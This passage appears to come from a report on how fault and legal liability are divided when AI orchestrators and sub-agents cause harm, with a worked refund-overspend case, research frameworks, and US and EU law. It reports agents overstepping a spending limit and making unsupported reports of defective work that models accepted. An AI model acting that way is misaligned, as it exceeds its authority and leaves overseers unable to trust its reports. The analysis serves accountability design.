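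The model probably shouldn't decide whether to accept responsibility or ask, because a model that complies with almost any safe-looking instruction may accept just as readily. Ordinary software could decide instead, for instance by stopping the task whenever the planned payments exceed the original limit. Tomašev and colleagues offer firebreaks as part of a framework, without an experiment showing how agents behave under them.

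### A separate contract for each handoff

De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan illustrate the problem with a freight booking. A company tells a logistics orchestrator to book cargo capacity within a fee ceiling. The orchestrator gives the search to a broker agent, which gives the booking to a carrier agent. The carrier agent commits to a port slot at fees above the ceiling, and nobody can reverse the booking. The port provides what it agreed to, so the company has no complaint against it. The fault could belong to the carrier agent for exceeding the ceiling, the broker for choosing that agent, or the orchestrator for delegating the work.

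RAILS treats each handoff as a new contract, signed by the agent that delegates and the one that accepts. The contract sets out the task, what the agent must not do, how to judge the result and what evidence will count. RAILS then judges each contract separately and updates each agent's record. It judges a delegating agent on its own work, and also on which agent it picked, the terms it set and the strength of evidence it required.

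Fault in the freight case would depend on which contract, if any, left out the ceiling. If every contract included it, the carrier agent broke its contract, and the broker's record would also reflect its choice of carrier agent. If the broker left the ceiling out, the carrier agent may have done everything it agreed to do, and the fault is in the terms the broker set.

Applied to the refunds, the rule gives a result close to the ordinary judgement about fault:

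| Contract | Terms | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Employee and orchestrator | Spend at most €5,000 in all | Broken, because the company spent €13,500 |
| Orchestrator and research sub-agent | Apply the current refund policy | Broken, if the current policy was available |
| Orchestrator and each payment sub-agent | Pay the listed refunds, up to €5,000 | Met |

The payment sub-agents are not charged with any fault. The orchestrator is charged with fault for both the overspend and the terms it gave them. The research sub-agent is charged separately for its own fault, so its supplier has a reason to repair it.

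However, the second row depends on the word "current". If the orchestrator had written only "apply the refund policy", the research sub-agent might have met its contract, and the orchestrator would be responsible for the vague wording. A language model writes these terms, so a contract can lose a requirement just as a prompt can. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan acknowledge this limit for the first contract in a chain. For example, if the agent forming the contract writes in the wrong date, later checks will compare the work with that date.

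The system also ranks evidence by how easily the acting agent could have made it up. An unsupported report from the agent ranks lowest, below a receipt from an outside system with no stake in the result. Each contract sets a minimum rank, and significant payments cannot be made on weaker evidence. In the refund case, the orchestrator's closing message would be very weak evidence, while the payment provider's receipts would show how much money left the company. An agent's right to delegate raises the risk score of its contract, and RAILS can require stronger evidence for delegated work than for work the agent does itself.

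De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan tested this evidence rule, but not their rule for dividing fault along a chain. They gave nine language models reports of finished work from a set of 180 invented cases. When the only evidence was the agent's own report, the models accepted between 0% and 96.7% of the defective work. With the minimum evidence standard in place, the system accepted none of it, because it refused to rely on such reports at all. It therefore rejected honest reports too. In about 1.23 million simulated events that included attacks, no payment went through on evidence below the minimum.

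The checks take time and money, and de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan accept that a $5 job doesn't justify six of them. Their system therefore uses a single automatic check for low-risk work and adds more, including a human arbiter, as the risk rises. The refund task would need five contracts, one for the orchestrator and one for each of its four sub-agents. Most of the contracts' terms are simple numbers, so checking them should be cheap.

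### Which rule fits the refund case

| Rule | Charge for the copied limit | Charge for the outdated policy | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge the creator (Quadri) | Orchestrator, if a signal fires | Orchestrator, if a signal fires | The software, on simulated attacks |
| Divide by delegation (Sun) | Payment sub-agents, if nobody reviews their work | Orchestrator, for accepting the list | Nothing yet |
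| Firebreak (Tomašev and colleagues) | Orchestrator, unless it stops and asks | Orchestrator, unless it stops and asks | Nothing yet |
| A contract for each handoff (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan) | Orchestrator | Research sub-agent or orchestrator, depending on the terms | The evidence standard, on invented cases |

Separate contracts fit the refund case best because two agents can be charged for two different mistakes without charging the payment sub-agents. They also need the most records. If the contract with the research sub-agent had been lost, nobody could tell whether that sub-agent had promised to use the current policy. Charging the orchestrator as the creator would then be a reasonable fallback, since it chose the sub-agent and its operator was in the best position to keep the contract. This would also discourage operators from losing records that might count against them.

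A firebreak can be added to any of the other rules because it acts before the payments and the others act afterward. The delegation weights are the hardest to defend as a way of charging faults. In the refund case, they assign the orchestrator no fault for the copied limit because it didn't review the payments, even though a review might have caught the mistake.

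## Who is legally liable when a sub-agent causes harm

A company can attribute a fault to an orchestrator in its own records, but a court can only order a person or an organisation to pay. In the refund case, the retailer bears the whole loss unless it can prove a claim against someone else. When a customer or other outsider is harmed, the court has to decide which of several companies owes compensation. Few laws deal with sub-agents directly, so courts would mostly have to adapt rules written for employees, contractors and manufactured goods.

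### How the law treats human sub-agents

Agency law covers relationships in which one person acts on another person's behalf and under that person's control. The standard American summary is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts often rely on it, although it isn't a statute.

In *Governing AI Agents* (2026), the legal scholar Noam Kolt sets out the law on delegation. A sub-agent is a person whom an agent appoints to do work that the agent has agreed to do for a principal. The agent is responsible to the principal for what the sub-agent does. If a human manager hired three clerks to pay a retailer's refunds, the manager would answer to the retailer for the clerks' work.

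Under agency law, an agent normally can't appoint sub-agents unless the principal's words or actions give it good reason to believe the principal consents, or it can't reach the principal in an emergency and has to act to protect the principal's interests. Codex was close to the normal rule in mid-2026, when it created sub-agents only at the user's explicit request. With Claude Code, the model usually decides when to delegate, so the user's consent would have to come from choosing a tool that works that way.

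A principal is liable to outsiders for an agent's wrongful act if the act was within the agent's authority or if the principal approved it afterwards. The principal is also liable for its own negligence in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling the agent, but only for foreseeable harm.

An agent's authority includes whatever the agent can reasonably understand the principal to want, since no instruction covers everything. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent who is allowed to spend $100 on a delivery and spends $150. If the extra spending was unauthorised, the agent must pay the $50 difference. By the same reasoning, a human orchestrator with a budget of €5,000 would owe the retailer €8,500.

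### Why these rules don't carry over to software

The orchestrator can't pay €8,500 because it can't own anything. Under the Restatement, an agent has to be a person, an organisation or some other entity that can have legal rights and obligations, and software is none of these. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), the law professor Deven Desai and the computer scientist Mark Riedl add that software can't consent to work for someone, and that the threat of a penalty doesn't influence it as it would a person.

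Applying only part of agency law to software could leave a victim with nobody to sue. When a human agent exceeds their authority, the principal may escape liability, but the victim can still sue the agent. If a court let a company escape liability for its software's unauthorised acts in the same way, the victim could not sue the software instead.

Kolt warns that a company could reduce its liability by supervising its agents less, because a principal's liability for an agent's wrongful acts depends partly on how much control the principal has. Sun's delegation weights have the same flaw, since an orchestrator that reviews nothing gets a weight of zero.

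Kolt proposes basing liability on which companies could have prevented the harm and which have the resources to repair it, rather than applying agency law directly to AI agents. A company's ability to prevent harm depends on what it knew, for instance from safety tests, and on whether it could change the agent's design or operation. Kolt also suggests a rule modelled on negligent selection and supervision for companies that design, deploy or oversee agents. The retailer could easily breach such a rule if its uncapped payment key caused an outsider a loss.

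These two tests can make different defendants liable. A small supplier may be the only company that could have made the research sub-agent check a policy's date, while the model provider has far more money. A court that gave most weight to resources would make the provider pay for mistakes it could hardly prevent.

Kolt also questions whether liability should be limited to foreseeable harm when the behaviour of AI agents is so hard to predict. Removing that limit would help victims but also make companies liable for harm that reasonable care would not have prevented. Agency law also expects more of an agent with special skills, so a specialised refund agent might have to meet a higher standard of care than a general one. Kolt worries that large developers would then avoid making specialised agents and leave the work to companies with fewer resources to make them safe.

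Desai and Riedl use agency law to identify harms that engineers should prevent. They rely heavily on APIs, the interfaces through which one program requests a service from another. An agent can't buy anything unless the seller's system accepts the order, and online commerce already has payment checks, refunds and buyer protection. They also want developers to train agents to be loyal to their users and to disclose whom they work for.

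Critics fault Kolt for asking AI agents to serve many people's interests without ranking those interests when they conflict. The objection is fair, but the critics' own approach is also incomplete. A payment API with a shared spending counter would have stopped the overspend, but no payment API could have detected that the refund policy was out of date. Better engineering also doesn't determine who pays when a safeguard is missing.

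### When the agents come from different companies

In a June 2026 post on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, Anita Srinivasan considers an agent from company X that hands work to an agent from company Y, which calls an agent from company Z. Nobody chose this combination in advance, because the agents selected one another during the run. Srinivasan examines three legal doctrines that might apply and finds a problem with each.

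In American product liability law, a component supplier is generally liable for harm caused by a defect in its component. If the component was sound, the supplier is usually liable only if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into a product and that integration made the product defective. The doctrine assumes that somebody designed the finished product and chose its parts. Srinivasan asks whether a company counts as the assembler when its orchestrator, rather than the company, chose the other agents.

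There is a reasonable case that Company X is liable for harm caused by a sub-agent, because it designed the orchestrator's method of selecting agents and could have limited the choice to agents it had tested. This argument is weaker if a customer connected the orchestrator to a marketplace of agents that Company X had never approved.

Under the doctrine of respondeat superior, employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. Srinivasan argues that the doctrine requires a principal who authorised the agent's specific actions, and that the chain of authority breaks when AI agents delegate across companies on their own.

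Under vicarious liability, an employer can be liable for an act it never authorised, or even prohibited, if the act was part of the employee's job. The main obstacle to applying this doctrine to sub-agents is that software isn't an employee. Even if a court accepted the comparison, an outside company's agent would look more like an independent contractor, and a company usually isn't liable for the wrongs of contractors it hires.

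When several companies cause the same harm, some legal systems let the victim recover the full amount from any one of them, and that company can then seek contributions from the others. Other systems limit each company to its own share. Srinivasan points out that a court needs to know what each developer contributed in order to divide the fault, and that it has no evidence of this without a record of what passed between the agents.

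Of the three, this doctrine seems to fit sub-agents best, because it doesn't require a court to treat software as an employee or a fixed part. It also depends most heavily on logs. Each wrongdoer is fully liable, so the victim doesn't have to prove exact shares, but the victim still has to show that each company sued did something wrong and contributed to the harm.

Srinivasan proposes three changes to the law:

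- Companies would have to log every handoff, including which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who developed it.
- Each agent would have a verifiable identity that leads to its developer.
- Legislators would decide how liability is divided when agents from several companies combine without direct human authorisation.

For the last of these, one option is to presume that the orchestrator's developer bears primary responsibility unless it proves otherwise. This would be sensible for the copied limit in the refund case. It would also give the developer a reason to keep logs, which it would need to show that the outdated policy came from someone else.

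The proposed handoff log would not settle that question on its own, because opening a file isn't a handoff and so wouldn't be logged. The developer would still need the supplier's trace.

### California's ban on one defence

Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff can't argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assembly Bill 316 added the section, which has been in force since 1 January 2026.

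The law firm Baker Botts links the rule to cases in which companies described their AI as a separate actor. For example, after Air Canada's customer service chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and lost the case.

The section doesn't make companies automatically liable for their agents. A defendant can still use any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and can present evidence of the fault of "any other person or entity". According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the state Senate added this part as a clarification. Baker Botts notes that a plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case.

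The law seems to bar every defendant who developed, modified or used the AI from blaming its autonomy. When three companies' systems interact, all three would therefore lose that defence, although Srinivasan complains that the law doesn't specify which one does. The law does lack a method for dividing liability among them, and each can still blame the other two.

Suppose the refund agents had leaked customers' addresses and a customer sued in California. The retailer couldn't argue that the orchestrator acted on its own, but it could argue that the supplier's sub-agent caused the leak. The supplier could answer that the orchestrator gave the sub-agent the addresses without warning that they were private. Without a record of the prompts, the court would have little basis for choosing between these accounts.

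The banned defence could also be hard to distinguish from a permitted one. A defendant can no longer argue that the agent decided by itself, but can still argue that no reasonable company could have foreseen what the agent would do. The same evidence may be used for both arguments. Judges will have to make sure that the foreseeability argument is really about what the company should have expected.

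### The European Union's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), on liability for defective products, defines software as a product. According to DataGuidance, a legal information service, one of the directive's recitals treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. Injured people have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

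National governments have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that Germany's version takes effect that day and covers apps, software and AI systems. The new rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December. An agent already on sale by then may therefore still fall under the older rules, unless the company later modifies it substantially.

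#### Which losses count

The directive compensates only natural persons, meaning human beings and not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage:

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to a family's computer | Yes, unless the computer is itself the defective product |
| Damage to a computer used only for work | No |
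| Deletion of a person's private photos | Yes |
| Deletion of a company's accounts | No |
| The retailer's €8,500 overspend | No |

The retailer can't claim for the overspend under the directive, both because it is a company and because it lost only money. Even a private person couldn't claim for an agent's bad purchases if the only harm was financial. Financial losses count when they result from damage the directive covers, such as the cost of recovering deleted photos. The directive leaves other claims under national law in place, so a buyer might still have a claim in contract.

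This is a serious limitation for agents that mostly handle payments, orders and business records. The directive will matter more when a sub-agent controls equipment or can access people's private files.

#### Which companies can be liable

Suppose the retailer also prints photo books. A supplier's sub-agent wrongly marks a customer's photos as expired, and the orchestrator has another sub-agent delete them. The customer might be able to sue several companies.

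The manufacturer of a defective product is liable, and a company that develops software for its own use can count as a manufacturer. The retailer might therefore count as one if it built the orchestrator itself. The manufacturer of a defective component is also liable if the component made the product defective and was within the control of the product's manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the customer can claim against an importer or an authorised representative. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it back into use also becomes its manufacturer.

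"Control" here includes authorising or consenting to someone else's connection of a component, which partly answers Srinivasan's question about who assembled the product. A developer that deliberately lets its orchestrator use outside agents has arguably consented to those connections, though a court could decide that consent requires knowing which agents they are. Even then, the sub-agent's maker could be liable, because the sub-agent is software and therefore a product itself.

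A court deciding whether a product is defective considers the safety that people are entitled to expect, including how the product might foreseeably interact with other products and how it might learn after release. A developer therefore can't defend an orchestrator simply by showing that it worked well alone.

Under the directive, the customer can recover the full amount from any liable company. The company that pays can then seek money from the others under national law, except that a manufacturer cannot pursue a small software supplier if it agreed in their contract not to. No company can reduce what it owes the customer by showing that a third party contributed to the harm, although the customer's own fault may reduce it. This spares the customer much of the argument between companies that California's law allows.

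A component maker isn't liable if the fault came from the larger product's design or from the instructions that product's manufacturer gave it, and this defence fits sub-agents particularly well. If the orchestrator's prompt had defined every photo older than a year as expired, the supplier might rely on this defence. It would have to produce the prompt and persuade the court that a prompt written by the orchestrator counts as the manufacturer's instruction.

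#### What happens when evidence is missing

If a claimant has enough evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose its relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help when the evidence is a log of thousands of machine-written entries.

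Several presumptions also help the claimant:

- If the defendant fails to disclose evidence as required, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- It presumes the same if the product broke a relevant safety rule or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect, causation or both, provided that the claimant first shows that what it is trying to prove is likely.

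The defendant can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

These rules work well against a company that withholds its logs but may work less well against one that never kept any, because the duty to disclose covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. The photo customer would then probably have to rely on the last presumption and show, without logs, that a defect was likely. A court might treat missing records as suspicious under national rules, but the directive contains no general duty to create them.

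Delay also helps the company. Claimants have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Claude Code deletes a sub-agent's trace after 30 days by default, so a customer who looks for the photos two months later is still within the time limit, but the best evidence may already be gone.

### Legal duties to keep logs

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires AI systems to record events automatically, but only if the act classes them as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Under Articles 19 and 26, the companies that provide and deploy these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Kolt cites several of the act's record-keeping and disclosure provisions as possible sources of information about AI systems.

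The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for most stand-alone systems. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the resulting package delayed a core part of the act. A company therefore shouldn't assume that its suppliers already keep these logs because of the AI Act.

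The refund system probably wouldn't be high-risk, since it doesn't decide who gets a job or a loan. If the retailer's agents assessed credit applications instead, the duty would matter. Even then, six months is much shorter than the three years a claimant may have under the product liability directive.

The act also doesn't require logs to form a delegation tree, so a company could record its system's events for six months and still be unable to tell which agent wrote a particular prompt. Srinivasan's proposal is better suited to sub-agents because it would require a record of every handoff, whatever the system's risk class.

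In January 2026, Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which Srinivasan describes as the first government framework aimed specifically at agents. It encourages organisations to limit an agent's risks in advance and to keep people meaningfully accountable. Because the framework is voluntary, a victim couldn't sue a company merely for ignoring it, but might still use it in a negligence case as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

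### The dispute over new liability rules

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have helped with claims that depend on a defendant's fault, which the product liability directive doesn't cover. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. Both companies and individuals could have used these rules, so they would have covered some business losses that the product liability directive leaves out.

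Incidents with AI agents revived the debate in autumn 2026. In October, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability legislation, according to Stanciuc. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake", and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wanted an act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules.

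*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's work on technology, also considers the AI Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents. Since 2 August, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models and fine them. But the disagreement isn't strictly along party lines, since Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right group, is among those who have spoken of gaps in the law.

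Kokalari and Virkkunen's argument is stronger on prevention than on compensation. The threat of a fine may make a model provider more careful, but the money doesn't go to a customer whose files an agent deleted. But reviving the 2022 proposal unchanged would do little for the refund case, because its disclosure rules concerned high-risk systems and it had no special rule for dividing liability among companies whose agents combined during a run.

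Two US Senate bills from 2025 take opposite approaches to AI liability. The AI LEAD Act, introduced by Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defective ones in federal court. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers who publish certain information about their AI from some lawsuits over professionals' use of it.

### Who pays for the refunds

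Suppose an outside supplier provided the research sub-agent, and the retailer ran the orchestrator and the payment sub-agents itself on another company's model. Customers have the simplest position, because anyone who was owed a refund and didn't get one could claim it from the retailer without finding out which agent had failed. The retailer might be able to recover the overpayments, since many legal systems let people reclaim money paid by mistake. But pursuing 150 customers for €60 each would probably annoy them and cost more than it recovered.

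The retailer would therefore look for a company to sue:

| Possible defendant | What the retailer would have to show | Records it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier of the research sub-agent | The sub-agent should have used the current policy and could have found it | The supplier's trace, the prompt and the history of the policy files |
| Model provider | The orchestrator received the words "in all" and dropped them, and the provider had promised the retailer better | The employee's message, the three payment prompts and the contract |
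| Payment provider | It had agreed to enforce a total of €5,000 | The contract |

The claim against the payment provider fails even with perfect logs, because the provider received valid requests under a valid key and nobody had told it about the limit.

The claim against the model provider is also weak. The retailer could prove that the model dropped a requirement only if it had the prompts, and it would still have to show that the provider had broken a legal duty. Desai and Riedl expect terms of service for AI agents to disclaim perfect operation, as ordinary software terms do. A negligence claim might also fail, because American courts often refuse to compensate a business for purely financial losses outside its contract.

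The retailer's best claim is against the supplier. Suppose their contract required the sub-agent to apply the current policy, and the records show that the current version was in the same folder. The supplier would have broken the contract, and the retailer could ask for the €9,000 it overpaid customers.

The supplier would answer that the retailer's orchestrator made the loss worse. If the orchestrator had divided the limit among the payment sub-agents, they would have paid 54 customers €90 each before stopping. The excess would have been 54 × €60 = €3,240. The supplier could offer that amount and argue that the remaining €5,760 was the retailer's fault. A court wouldn't have to accept this split of the loss, but it would need the three payment prompts to consider it.

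This claim could easily fail for lack of logs. The retailer has the inflated list, which proves that the amounts were wrong but not why. If the supplier's trace is gone, the supplier can suggest that the folder contained only the old policy. If the retailer has also overwritten its files without keeping their history, it can't disprove this. The retailer also couldn't rely on the product liability directive's presumptions, because the directive doesn't cover its loss.

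The employee needs the records too, because the retailer might accuse them of approving €5,000 for each payment sub-agent. The best defence would be the original message, which says "in all".

A retailer can deal with much of this in its contract with the supplier. The contract could require the supplier to keep the sub-agent's traces for as long as either side can sue, and to hand them over in a dispute. It could also make the supplier bear the loss from any wrong list whose trace is missing. The supplier would probably charge more for that risk, but it could lower the risk cheaply by keeping the traces.
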